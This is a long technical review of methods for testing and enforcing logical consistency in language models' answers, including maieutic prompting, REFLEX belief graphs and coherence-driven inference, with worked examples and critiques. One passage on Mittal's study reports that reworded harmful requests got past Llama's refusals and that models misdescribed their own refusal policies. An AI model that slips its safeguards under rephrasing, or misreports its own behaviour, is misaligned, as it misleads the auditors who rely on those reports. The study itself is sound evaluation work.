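One method asks the model to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false. Given "spiders give live birth", the model has to continue both "True, because…" and "False, because…". A model can usually produce something plausible either way, so an explanation passes only if the model accepts it and rejects its negation. For example, "spiders lay eggs" passes if the model accepts it and rejects "spiders don't lay eggs". When an explanation fails, the method asks the model why that explanation would be true and why it would be false, which produces a tree. It then removes any branch that never reaches an explanation that passes.

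Each explanation at the end of a branch gets a belief weight:

weight = (p − n)/(p + n),

where p is the model's probability that the explanation is true and n is its probability that the negation is true. If p = 0.9 and n = 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If n = 0.7, the weight falls to 0.125, because the model leans towards accepting both. Other weights measure how strongly each explanation supports the verdict above it. A MaxSAT solver then finds the verdicts that satisfy the most weight, including a verdict on the original statement.

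On three sets of commonsense questions, maieutic prompting was up to 20% more accurate than other prompting methods of the time. But the best version used an outside inference model to find relations between the explanations. This version scored 72.5%, while one that relied on GPT-3's own probabilities scored 65.6%, so almost seven points of accuracy came from constraints that the tested model hadn't supplied.

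### How REFLEX builds a belief graph

Maieutic prompting never asks whether the model accepts the rules behind its explanations. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner and colleagues point out that it may therefore hold a model to rules that the model would reject if asked. Their system, REFLEX, adds this check. It also allows several premises to support a conclusion jointly, and it considers all the candidate answers to a question together:

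1. REFLEX turns each answer option into a statement.
2. It asks the model for premises that would together entail the statement.
3. It asks whether the model accepts each premise and, separately, whether the premises imply the statement. Each verdict comes with a confidence.
4. It adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that the model should accept exactly one of the two.
5. It repeats these steps for the premises and negations, to a depth of up to five levels.
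6. It adds a hard rule that at least one answer option must be true and a soft rule that no two are.
7. A MaxSAT solver finds the verdicts with the lowest total penalty for changed answers and broken rules.

Kassner and colleagues call the result a belief graph, and it has over 350 nodes for an average question. The solver takes less than a millisecond, but building the graph can take minutes because it requires hundreds of calls to the model. The model, Entailer, has 11 billion parameters and was specially trained to generate and check premises.

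Entailer's raw confidences were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so Kassner and colleagues rescaled them. For a raw confidence c,

weight of a verdict = e^(9(c − 1))

weight of a rule from premises = 1.02 × e^(36(c − 1)).

When confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.9, a verdict's weight falls from 0.91 to 0.41, but a rule's weight falls from 0.71 to 0.03. REFLEX therefore nearly ignores any rule that the model isn't almost certain of. Negation rules have a fixed weight of 1.1, and no verdict can weigh more than 1. So if the model accepts both a statement and its negation, changing one verdict incurs a smaller penalty than breaking the negation rule, unless the change breaks other rules.

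REFLEX drops a negation rule if the model's scores for a statement and its negation differ by 0.3 or less, on the grounds that the model is uncertain. But the scores would also be close if both were very high, so this cutoff may discard some of the clearest contradictions.

### Resolving a conflict about melting ice

One of the paper's belief graphs comes from a question about what happens when someone heats ice. The options are that the ice changes chemically, leaves a puddle, or gets colder. Entailer rejected the correct answer, "heating ice will leave a puddle".

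Its other verdicts conflicted with this one. It accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two premises imply the answer it had rejected. It also rejected "heating ice will not leave a puddle", so it had rejected both a statement and its negation.

The solver compares the ways to resolve this. Suppose Entailer rejected the puddle answer with a confidence of 0.6 and its negation with 0.95, accepted each premise with 0.98, and accepted the rule with 0.99. (These confidences are illustrative.) After rescaling, and leaving out the rest of the graph, the penalties are:

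| Change | Penalty for changed verdicts | Penalty for broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 + 1.10 | 1.81 |
| Accept "will leave a puddle" | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Accept "will not leave a puddle" | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.35 |
| Reject "heating ice makes it melt" | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.94 |
| Reject "heating ice makes it melt" and accept "will not leave a puddle" | 0.84 + 0.64 | 0 | 1.47 |

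Accepting the puddle answer incurs by far the smallest penalty, so REFLEX accepted it. The system then discards any rules that still conflict with the new verdicts and presents the remaining graph as its explanation. Kassner and colleagues call this explanation faithful because the whole system chose its answer this way, but they make no claim about how Entailer reasons internally.

### Results and errors

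Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about elementary science. The consistency score again counts only applicable rules. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
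| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy gain on EntailmentBank amounts to about two questions. Accuracy had risen by 3.2 points on the separate questions used to tune the settings, so most of that gain didn't carry over to new questions. Consistency improved by about as much on the new questions as on the tuning set.

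Most of the consistency gain came from rules that the researchers imposed. On the tuning questions, the full system raised consistency from 87.5% to 96.1%. Consistency reached only 90.4% when the solver ran without the negation rules, 93.8% without the rules built from the model's own premises, and 95.8% without the rules about competing answers.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX still got wrong. About 30% of the errors involved a missing rule. For example, when asked which loss a human cannot survive, REFLEX answered a lung instead of the liver because the graph didn't include the fact that people can live with one lung. About another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct.

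Bad rules, ambiguous statements and questions with several valid answers accounted for about 10% each. In one bad rule, the model reasoned that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, that breathing is a kind of movement, and that some people therefore don't mind not breathing for an hour. In another case, the word "always" was ambiguous. The model rejected mountain glaciers as a source that could always provide fresh water, because glaciers won't always exist. These percentages are rough. The paper says they total more than 100% because the categories overlap, but the listed figures add up to only 90%.

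### The circularity objection

The main problem with self-supplied constraints is that enforcing them can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as another question about fresh water shows. Entailer correctly rejected river deltas as a reservoir that could always provide fresh water. But it also firmly accepted two false premises, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The correct answer conflicted with these premises, so REFLEX changed it to a wrong one. If Entailer had also been wrong about river deltas from the start, its answers would have been more consistent and REFLEX would have found no conflict.

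Circularity can therefore hide a conflict when the answers and the rules share an error, or create a false one when a rule is wrong. Rules from other sources can be wrong too, but their errors are less likely to match the model's.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that can stay hidden because a model repeats them in all 15 random samples as well as in its most likely answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

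Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that flags questions on which the sampled answers vary. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones 82% to 92% of the time for errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time for repeated errors, which is close to chance or below it. This failure is partly due to the test's design, since they selected the repeated errors because the samples agreed. They didn't ask for reasons, so their results don't show how often a model supports a repeated error with false premises.

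Their comparison between models is more useful here. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did so. Adding information from a second model's internal states improved the detection of repeated errors in every test. Relations from an outside model also worked better in maieutic prompting. Asking a second model is a better check than asking the first one again, though the two may still share some errors if they were trained on much the same text.

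The objection applies less to negation rules. These rules come from logic, so bad reasons from the model can't mask the contradiction when it accepts both a statement and its negation. Negation rules don't help with a false belief that the model holds firmly, though, because accepting "a river delta is a reservoir" and rejecting its negation is consistent.

### Holding a model to its own commitments

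One reply to the objection is that the method is meant to test whether a model's answers agree with its own commitments, whatever the facts are. On this view, the method succeeded in the river delta case. The model accepted two premises, accepted that they implied a conclusion, and rejected the conclusion. These answers can't all be correct, and someone who relies on the model would want to know this even if the conclusion is false.

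This reply defends the claim that the model's commitments conflict, but it doesn't show that repairing the conflict makes the answers more accurate. REFLEX's nearly unchanged accuracy gives no reason to expect that it does. A high score is also hard to interpret, because it shows only that the reasons the model happened to give don't conflict with its answers. The missing fact about lungs, for example, would have exposed a conflict if the model had accepted it when asked.

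Comparisons between models are also difficult, because each model states its own rules. A model that supports "spiders give live birth" with "spiders bear live young" has only restated its answer, so it is less likely to contradict itself than a model that gives informative reasons. To compare two models fairly, a researcher would have to test both on the same rules, perhaps by pooling the rules that each had stated.

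The reply also depends on the model accepting the rule. *Elenchus* (2026), which describes a way to build knowledge bases through dialogue, makes this condition explicit. A respondent has a set of commitments and a set of denials. When someone claims that these conflict, the respondent can either withdraw a commitment or denial, or contest the claim by rejecting the inference. A model could contest the rule about breathing in the same way, which would remove the false conflict. However, a model that contested every rule would never be inconsistent, so a researcher should report the share of contested rules along with the score.

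Salla and colleagues' repair method can either withdraw a commitment entirely or weaken it, for example by dropping an extra conclusion that the system had drawn from an answer while keeping the answer.

A model may also accept a premise that did not cause its answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B helped other models predict how each would respond to changed prompts. None of the five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8, did better with the original models' explanations than without them. After training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A conflict between two stated commitments still stands, but these results count against treating the stated reasons as an account of how the model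 reached its answer.

### When a model can correct itself

A model's own constraints can make it more accurate under some conditions. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. In their method, a model generates statements, along with others that these would imply or contradict. The method then finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false without breaking any of these relations, and trains the model on the result.

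For Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, this raised accuracy at checking factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside labels. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5%. Training only on the initial statements, with no implications or contradictions, gave 80.0%. The margins of error are about three to five points, so the difference between 80.0% and 83.5% is weak evidence that adding implications and contradictions helped.

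Akyürek and colleagues also prove that training on self-generated text can improve a model's accuracy on a particular question. Suppose the model answers the question correctly with probability r and answers the related questions it generates correctly with probability at least s. Training improves its accuracy on the original question if seeing a correct related answer raises its average chance of success to at least r/s. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the chance must rise to at least 0.75. With s = 0.5, it would have to rise to 1.2, which is impossible. The proof therefore gives no guarantee when the related answers are often wrong, which is the case at issue in the circularity objection. It also uses a simplified method without the consistency step, so it shows that correct related answers can help but doesn't show that removing contradictions does.

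Later work found good results with larger models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, choose true-or-false labels for a whole set of examples by maximising

U = αP − I.

P is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, I is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets their relative weight. The researchers supply simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. Without such rules, giving every example the same label could score well. Training on the chosen labels worked as well as training on correct ones for maths solutions (with Llama 3 8B) and for claims about common misconceptions (with Llama 3 70B).

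Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. Without telling the model, they counted the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the word "sun". Fitting a model's judgments together can bring out only distinctions that the model has already learned.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that this kind of self-improvement works when the model's initial probabilities are a good approximation of the process that produced the data. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that repairing contradictions between a model's answers could recover the truth when errors were sparse. Both results fit the river delta case, where two of the three statements were wrong and outweighed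 the correct one.

### Rules elicited from newer models

Some later systems keep the arguments for and against a claim but replace the solver with a formula. *MArgE* (2025) describes one, ArgLLMs, in which a model writes a tree of arguments that support or attack a claim and gives each a strength. The formula works up the tree, adjusting each argument's strength based on the arguments that support or attack it. The system judges the claim true if its final strength is at least 0.5. The same model writes and rates the arguments, so the circularity objection applies here too. *MArgE* responds by combining arguments from several models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) instead trains both the writing and rating of arguments, and adds "uncertain" as a possible verdict.

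Researchers have also asked models for rules about their own behaviour. This avoids part of the circularity problem, because a stated rule can be compared with what the model does. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 how they handle 45 categories of harmful request, then tested them on such requests in separate conversations. The score is the share of responses that the stated rule predicted correctly, averaged over categories.

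| Model | Score | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.245 | 0 |

The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories, mostly because the model was too vague about its policy or declined to describe it. Llama's stated policy was to refuse every request in 36 of the 45 categories, but it often complied. Rewording the requests accounts for much of this compliance. Llama refused 56% of the harmful requests in their original form but only 19% of the reworded versions, so its low score reflects how easily rewording got past its refusals as well as how inaccurately it described them.

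Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the stated rules and judge unclear responses. Mittal says this avoids circular self-assessment because DeepSeek-V3.1 is external to the four models tested, but it is one of the four, so its own result still relies on self-assessment.

In the *Self-CTRL* experiments, training only the stated rules to match the behaviour raised an outside model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training only the behaviour cut the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. Both methods increase agreement between the rules and the behaviour, but only the second makes the model safer. The paper gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An accurate statement of this rule would be perfectly consistent with the model's behaviour and useful to an auditor, even though the rule is a bad policy.

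## Consistency ratings from a language model

REFLEX and similar methods prompt a model for reasons and turn them into rules. A researcher can instead give a model a finished list of statements and ask it to rate how well each pair fits together. The ratings become the weights of a coherence graph. No one has to write rules for the subject in advance, and the model that rates the statements can be different from the one under test, which avoids some of the circularity of testing a model against rules it supplied itself.

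Steve Huntsman and several co-authors developed this approach in 2024 and 2025 under the name coherence-driven inference. They use it to decide which statements in an argument to accept, but the same graph can score a model's answers. Once the weights are fixed, the researcher enters the tested model's verdicts and computes the weighted share of constraints they satisfy.

### Rating pairs from 0 to 10

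The ratings must depend on whether two statements fit together, not on whether they are true. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, tested this with ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, both since superseded. They asked each model to explain the logical relationship between two claims and then rate their consistency from 0 to 10, repeating each prompt 100 times. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave a 0 to the pair "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat", because science supports one and refutes the other. But the two claims don't contradict each other, since life could evolve on a flat planet. ChatGPT 4 made no such mistakes in its ratings or in the explanations the researchers checked.

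The full procedure, as Huntsman describes it, has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the main statements from a text and replaces pronouns with names, so that each statement makes sense alone.
2. A reasoning model gets the whole list in one prompt. It picks out the pairs that are related and rates each pair from 0 to 10.
3. A program rescales each rating r to a weight w = r/5 − 1. A rating of 0 becomes −1, and a rating of 10 becomes 1. Unrelated pairs get a weight of 0.
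4. The researcher repeats steps 2 and 3, usually 25 to 50 times, and takes the median weight for each pair.
5. A program finds the best cut, which is the split of the statements with the highest cut coherence (negative weight cut minus positive weight cut).

A rating of 5 also becomes 0, so statements that are related but only half consistent get the same value as unrelated ones. This matters because models sometimes give middle ratings for reasons other than partial conflict. ChatGPT 4 once gave a 5 to "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat", on the grounds that they form a possible but not certain chain of reasoning. The two statements are consistent, even though neither implies the other.

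The prompt also contradicts itself. It includes several instructions to ignore whether the statements are true, and then an instruction to give a 0 to any pair in which one is true and the other false. Perhaps this means pairs in which the truth of one would make the other false. Taken literally, the instruction repeats the mistake that ChatGPT 3.5 made about evolution. A rater that followed it literally, and gave every other related pair a 10, would produce a graph with no internal conflict. The best cut of that graph would separate the statements the rater judges true from those it judges false. Scoring another model against the graph would therefore measure how far the two models agree about the facts.

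### The Oval Office example

Huntsman's first worked example is the televised argument between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. GPT-4o extracted the claims from the transcript, and Huntsman edited them down to 19 statements. Six of these, shortened here, are about how to end the war in Ukraine.

| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| a | Diplomacy requires engaging both sides, and open hostility towards Putin would hinder it |
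| e | A ceasefire should come first, because it is easier to achieve than full peace |
| k | Three-way diplomacy that includes the US offers the best route to peace |
| o | Russia has held parts of Ukraine since 2014 and has consistently broken agreements |
| p | Diplomacy between Ukraine and Russia has repeatedly failed because of Russian violations |
| r | A ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless, because Russia has a history of breaking agreements |

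OpenAI's o3-mini rated the pairs five times. Huntsman kept the links that appeared in most of the runs, averaged their ratings and sorted the results into five levels (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). The statements a, e and k support each other with weights of 1, and so do o, p and r. Three links of weight −1 (e–p, e–r and k–p) and three of weight 0.5 (a–p, a–r and k–r) connect the two groups.

Six statements can be split in 32 ways, because reversing every verdict gives the same split. The best split separates the two groups and cuts all three negative links and all three positive ones, so its cut coherence is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Without the sorting into levels, its cut coherence would be about 1.2. The next best split moves statement a to the other group and has a cut coherence of 0.5. Accepting all six statements gives 0.

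The shares of weight satisfied are much closer together. A model that accepts everything satisfies 7.5 of the total weight of 10.5, or 71%, and the best split satisfies 9, or 86%.

The cut doesn't determine which group to accept. Huntsman gives priority to o, the only one of the six that isn't speculative, and therefore also accepts p and r and rejects a, e and k. Someone who gave priority to e would reach the opposite conclusion from the same graph.

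A more basic problem is that none of the three negative links is a contradiction. Diplomacy can be the best way to achieve peace even if it has failed repeatedly, and a ceasefire can be the right first step even if it needs guarantees to mean anything. The ratings reflect that these statements came from opposing sides of an argument, and o3-mini gave most of them a 0. Accepting all six statements would be coherent, but a model that did so would lose 3 units of weight.

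### What repeated runs can correct

Huntsman has since replaced averages with medians, which are less sensitive to a single odd rating. Huntsman's slides list the ratings from each of the five Oval Office runs, so the medians can be computed. The links a–r and k–r were each missing from two runs and were rated 5 in a third run. If a missing link counts as 0, both have a median weight of 0 and disappear. The link a–p gets 0.4, e–p gets −0.6, and e–r and k–p stay at −1. The best cut is the same, but its coherence rises to 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2.

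To check that a median graph is stable, Huntsman takes random subsets of the runs and measures how far their median graphs lie from the median of all the runs. The distance has to reach zero once a subset includes every run, so only the speed of the decline is informative. In one example in *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (Huntsman, 2025), the distance didn't fall below a tenth of its starting value until the subsets contained 28 of the 30 runs. This is weak evidence of stability, since any two subsets that large are nearly identical.

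Repetition reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose a model misreads the sign of a link in 20% of runs, independently each time. The majority of five runs is then wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 runs 0.04% of the time. But if the model misreads the sign in 60% of runs, the majority is wrong 68% of the time with five runs and 85% with 25. The median graph converges smoothly in both cases, so convergence doesn't show whether the graph is correct.

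Repeating the ratings also doesn't correct for the choice of statements. Huntsman used two lists of statements to analyse the Melian Dialogue, in which the historian Thucydides has Athens demand the surrender of the island of Melos. In the 12-statement version, the best cut put the Athenian claim that hope is unreliable on the Melian side, and the Melian warning that aggression would make new enemies for Athens on the Athenian side. Huntsman treats this as a discovery about the argument and connects it to the war's later outcome. In the 20-statement version, the corresponding claims were both grouped with the side that made them. At least one of these results is therefore an artefact of how GPT-4o summarised the text.

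Compound statements cause a related problem. For the oral argument in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case on school segregation, the best cut grouped the claims against segregation with three statements from the lawyer defending it. Huntsman interprets this grouping as a resolution that mirrors the Supreme Court's reasoning. But one of the three statements is that segregation harms Black children and is legally insignificant. Its first half supports the case against segregation, while its second half contradicts another statement in the same group, that segregation is itself unconstitutional. Splitting the compound statement in two would allow one half to be accepted and the other rejected.

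### Rebuilding a known graph

The Oval Office graph is hard to check because nobody knows the correct weights. To avoid this problem, Huntsman and Thomas start with a graph and generate statements to match it, so they can check a model's reconstruction against the original.

They draw links between statements at random, make sure that the graph is connected, and mark each link as consistent or inconsistent. They then cover the links with groups in which every statement is linked to every other, and give each group its own subject, such as a room. Where two statements in a group should be inconsistent, they get opposite properties of that room. Where they should be consistent, they get properties that don't clash. Statements with no link never share a room. One of their examples has five statements:

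| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| a | The living room is hot |
| b | The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold |
| c | The kitchen is bright |
| d | The kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot |
| e | The living room is bright and the bedroom is cold |

The pairs a–b, b–d and d–e are inconsistent, and the pairs a–e, b–c, b–e and c–d are consistent. The other three pairs have no room in common, so they are not linked. Huntsman and Thomas prove that their method produces matching statements for any graph.

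The benchmark has 76 graphs of 5 to 23 statements each. Half are sparse, with about 20% of the pairs of statements linked, and half are dense, with about 73% linked. A model must label each pair as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. The score is micro F1, which pools the decisions on all the pairs in a graph and runs from 0 to 1.

In the first version, from February 2025, the best results came from models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.90 on sparse graphs and 0.69 on dense ones, and the open model QwQ-32B averaged 0.92 and 0.62. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, came close, with about 0.90 and 0.6. Microsoft's small Phi-4 scored about 0.4 on both. Scores varied a good deal from graph to graph, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.20 for the two best models.

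The scores on sparse graphs are less impressive than they look. If micro F1 counts all three labels, as Huntsman and Thomas's description suggests, it equals the share of pairs that the model labels correctly. A model that called every pair unrelated would then score about 0.80 on sparse graphs and 0.27 on dense ones. On this reading, o1-mini beats that baseline by more on dense graphs, where it scores 0.69, than on sparse ones, where it scores 0.90.

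The August 2025 revision, *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, adds results for o3-mini and o4-mini. Its abstract reports that these models and o1-mini reconstruct sparse graphs perfectly half the time. To reconstruct a graph of 15 statements perfectly, a model must label all 105 pairs correctly. If a model is perfect on half the graphs and averages 0.90 overall, it must average 0.80 on the other half. Its errors are then concentrated in certain graphs, so a researcher can't assume that any one graph has the average number of mistakes.

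All these models are well behind current ones, which would probably do better. Reasoning models also had a large advantage in other work from the same period. In *Are LLMs Truly Graph-Savvy?*, Demirci, Kerur and Singh tested 15 models on five graph-building tasks, on subjects such as delivery networks and quantum circuits, and the reasoning models solved more than twice as many as the others.

### What the templates leave out

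Even a perfect score on this benchmark would be little evidence that the ratings in the Oval Office example are accurate, because the benchmark tests a much simpler task. The prompt uses symbols, as in "q_1 is P AND q_2 is P", where P and !P are opposites. It lists all the subjects and properties and includes an instruction not to link statements that have no subject in common. The model therefore only has to look for matching symbols and never has to judge whether two statements are related, which is one of the harder parts of rating a real argument.

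The benchmark also requires a sign rather than a rating from 0 to 10, so it can't show whether an 8 means something different from a 6. It also doesn't require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that penguins can't fly.

Huntsman and Thomas tested a form of uncertainty by replacing "P" with statements such as "0.619 * P", and scores barely changed. But they told the model in the prompt that 0.5 or more counts as P and anything less as !P, so it only had to compare each number with 0.5. That task is very different from judging how strongly "Russia has consistently broken agreements" counts against a ceasefire.

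Wording can matter even within the templates. Huntsman and Thomas gave some of the statements to a small inference model, which wrongly found a contradiction between "q_2 is !P" and "q_4 is !P", even though they are about different subjects. When they rewrote the statements in formal logic, the model labelled every pair correctly.

Huntsman reports seeing no hallucinations in the pairwise ratings and suggests this is because the model only has to compare two statements it has been given. The benchmark gives some reason for caution. In 10 of 608 attempts, Gemini 2.0 Flash added statements that weren't in the list, and Huntsman and Thomas dropped those attempts from its score. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) traces many of reasoning models' mistakes in graph colouring, another constraint problem, to features of the problem that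 the models invented. In a coherence graph, the equivalent would be a link between two unrelated statements.

### When true answers break the constraints

Correct ratings can still produce a misleading score, because two statements can be consistent without supporting each other. A positive constraint requires a reason to accept or reject both statements together, but a rating of 10 means only that both could be true.

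The five statements about rooms show how much this matters. Suppose the living room is hot and dark, the kitchen is cold and bright, and the bedroom is cold. Then a and c are true, and b, d and e are false. A model that gives exactly these answers satisfies only two of the seven constraints, a–b and b–e:

| Constraint | Type | Correct verdicts | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | negative | accept, reject | yes |
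| b–d | negative | reject, reject | no |
| d–e | negative | reject, reject | no |
| a–e | positive | accept, reject | no |
| b–c | positive | reject, accept | no |
| b–e | positive | reject, reject | yes |
| c–d | positive | accept, reject | no |

The score is 2/7, well below the average of 1/2 that coin tosses would give, even though the answers are true and the graph is the one in the benchmark's answer key. The living room can be hot without being bright, so a–e shouldn't require the same verdict on both. Also, two statements that can't both be true may both be false.

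One-way rules fix this. An inconsistent pair becomes the clause "not both", and a consistent pair adds no constraint unless one statement implies the other. The room statements then have three clauses, and the true answers satisfy all of them. As with other one-way rules, a model could satisfy every clause by rejecting every statement, so the researcher would also have to report how many statements the model accepted.

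The full Oval Office graph has the same weakness. Of its 35 links, 31 are positive. One of the strongest joins "Ukraine is in a weak negotiating position and depends on the United States" with "Ukraine has expressed gratitude multiple times", though many people would consistently accept one and reject the other. A model that accepted all 19 statements would satisfy 87% of the weight, even though they include both that Zelenskyy hasn't shown enough gratitude and that Ukraine has expressed gratitude many times, a pair that o3-mini rated 0 in every run.

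With so many positive links, even the best cut may accept a contradiction. One of Huntsman's cybersecurity examples includes the statements that a certain network port is often open on Windows computers and that it is rarely open. The link between them is negative, but the best cut accepts both, because rejecting either would lose more weight from broken positive links than it would gain. Huntsman therefore considers only cuts that accept exactly one of the two, which in effect makes their contradiction a hard constraint.

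### The USS *Vincennes* comparison

Huntsman and Thomas also compared a model's ratings with an expert's. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down. In 1992 Thagard built a coherence graph of the captain's decision by hand, using evidence from the official investigation and rival hypotheses about the aircraft, which was known as Track 4131. The graph has 21 statements and 36 linked pairs.

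In summer 2024, Huntsman and Thomas gave ChatGPT 4 part of the investigation report as background and had it rate each of the 36 pairs ten times. They kept Thagard's choice of which pairs to link, so the comparison covers only the ratings. They examined the four pairs on which the median rating differed most from Thagard's, judged ChatGPT's rating better in all four cases, and called its performance superhuman.

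Two of these four pairs don't support that claim. Thagard put negative links between "Track 4131 was taking off" and both "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 intended to attack". Huntsman and Thomas object that these statements are obviously consistent, since a fighter also has to take off. But negative constraints in Thagard's theory represent competition as well as contradiction. An attack and an ordinary departure are rival explanations of what the crew saw, so accepting one should count against the other in the graph. Huntsman's later paper concedes that Thagard recognised both pairs as consistent and treated them as inconsistent "for technical reasons", but still counts them in ChatGPT's favour.

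In this case, Thagard's links also fit the facts better. The aircraft was an airliner that had just taken off, so the correct verdicts are to reject "F-14" and "intended to attack" and to accept "taking off". These verdicts satisfy both of Thagard's negative constraints but would break the positive constraints that high consistency ratings produce.

The third pair is "Track 4131 intended to attack" and "Track 4131 was not responding to verbal warnings". ChatGPT listed technical failures and misunderstandings as other possible explanations for the silence. These are good reasons not to treat silence as proof of an attack, but they don't affect whether both statements could be true. ChatGPT seems to have rated the strength of the evidence here, whereas it rated only consistency in the first two pairs.

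ChatGPT's rating is easiest to defend on the fourth pair, which links the absence of reported electronic emissions to the hypothesis that the aircraft was an airliner. Its explanation was that airliners normally emit navigation and communication signals, so the absence of signals counts against an airliner.

The comparison therefore shows one fairly clear improvement out of 36 pairs, and the people who judged it had designed the method and knew which ratings came from the model. In a better test, several experts and the model would answer the same two questions about each pair: whether both statements could be true, and whether they are rival explanations. Someone else would then judge the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. The choice of links would need a separate test.

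### How misread signs change the score

Suppose that all the links have equal weight and that the rater gets the sign of each one wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. If the tested model satisfies a constraint, the researcher records it as satisfied only when the sign is right. If the model violates the constraint, the researcher records it as satisfied only when the sign is wrong. A true satisfied share of s is therefore measured, on average, as

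s′ = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e.

With s = 0.95 and e = 0.1, s′ = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The table gives other values.

| True share | e = 0.05 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The errors pull every score towards one half, the level of random verdicts. With the rescaled score 2s − 1, which puts random verdicts at 0, the relation is simply

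2s′ − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2s − 1).

An error rate of 10% therefore moves a score a fifth of the way toward chance. It also shrinks the difference between two models by a fifth, so true scores of 0.95 and 0.85 become 0.86 and 0.78. The order of the models stays the same on average, but telling them apart takes more constraints.

A researcher who knows e can undo the effect with s = (s′ − e)/(1 − 2e), but the result depends heavily on e. A measured 0.86 corresponds to a true share of 0.95 if e is 0.1, but only 0.90 if e is 0.05. The measured share also varies randomly from one graph to another, with a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/m) for m links. For a graph the size of the *Vincennes* one, with 36 links and e = 0.1, that is 5 percentage points.

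The benchmark scores don't give a value for e, because micro F1 combines misread signs with missing and spurious links, which have different effects. Links that the rater misses at random don't change the average score, because they drop out of both the satisfied weight and the total. Spurious links act more like misread signs. If a fraction f of the links is spurious and the model satisfies half of those by chance, a true share s is measured as (1 − f)s + f/2. Even a low rate of spurious links can matter in a sparse graph, where most pairs are unrelated. For example, a graph of 20 statements might have 38 real links and 152 unrelated pairs. If the rater links 5% of the unrelated pairs, it adds about 8 spurious links, or 17% of the new total, and a true share of 0.95 is measured as about 0.87.

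The formula for misread signs also assumes that positive and negative links are equally likely to be wrong. Suppose a graph has 80 positive and 20 negative links, and the rater labels half of the negative ones positive but makes no other mistakes. A model that satisfies every true constraint scores 90%, because it violates the ten mislabelled links. A model that says yes to everything should score 80%, but it also scores 90%, because it satisfies those ten links. The score therefore can't distinguish the best possible answers from answers that ignore the statements. A rater that is too generous and finds most pairs in an argument broadly consistent would make this kind of error.

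Rating errors may also depend on the tested model's answers, especially when the same model gives both the verdicts and the ratings. Mistakes common to both can then hide conflicts, as with self-supplied rules. Such errors raise the score instead of lowering it, and correcting for e with the formula would raise it further.

Misread signs do more damage when the ratings are used to choose verdicts than when they are used to score them. If a statement has only one link and the rest of the graph is right, misreading that link's sign reverses the statement's verdict, so the probability of a reversal is 0.1 when e = 0.1. With three links of equal weight, at least two must be misread, and the probability falls to 0.028. The benchmark's sparse graphs of 15 statements typically have 15 links, an average of two per statement, so many verdicts depend on one or two ratings. Denser graphs would protect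 better against misread signs, but the models reconstructed these graphs least accurately.

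## Contradictions that appear only in larger sets of answers

Some contradictions involve three or more answers, and rating pairs can't find them, however accurate the ratings are. Suppose a model accepts these statements:

- a: Ann is taller than Ben
- b: Ben is taller than Cal
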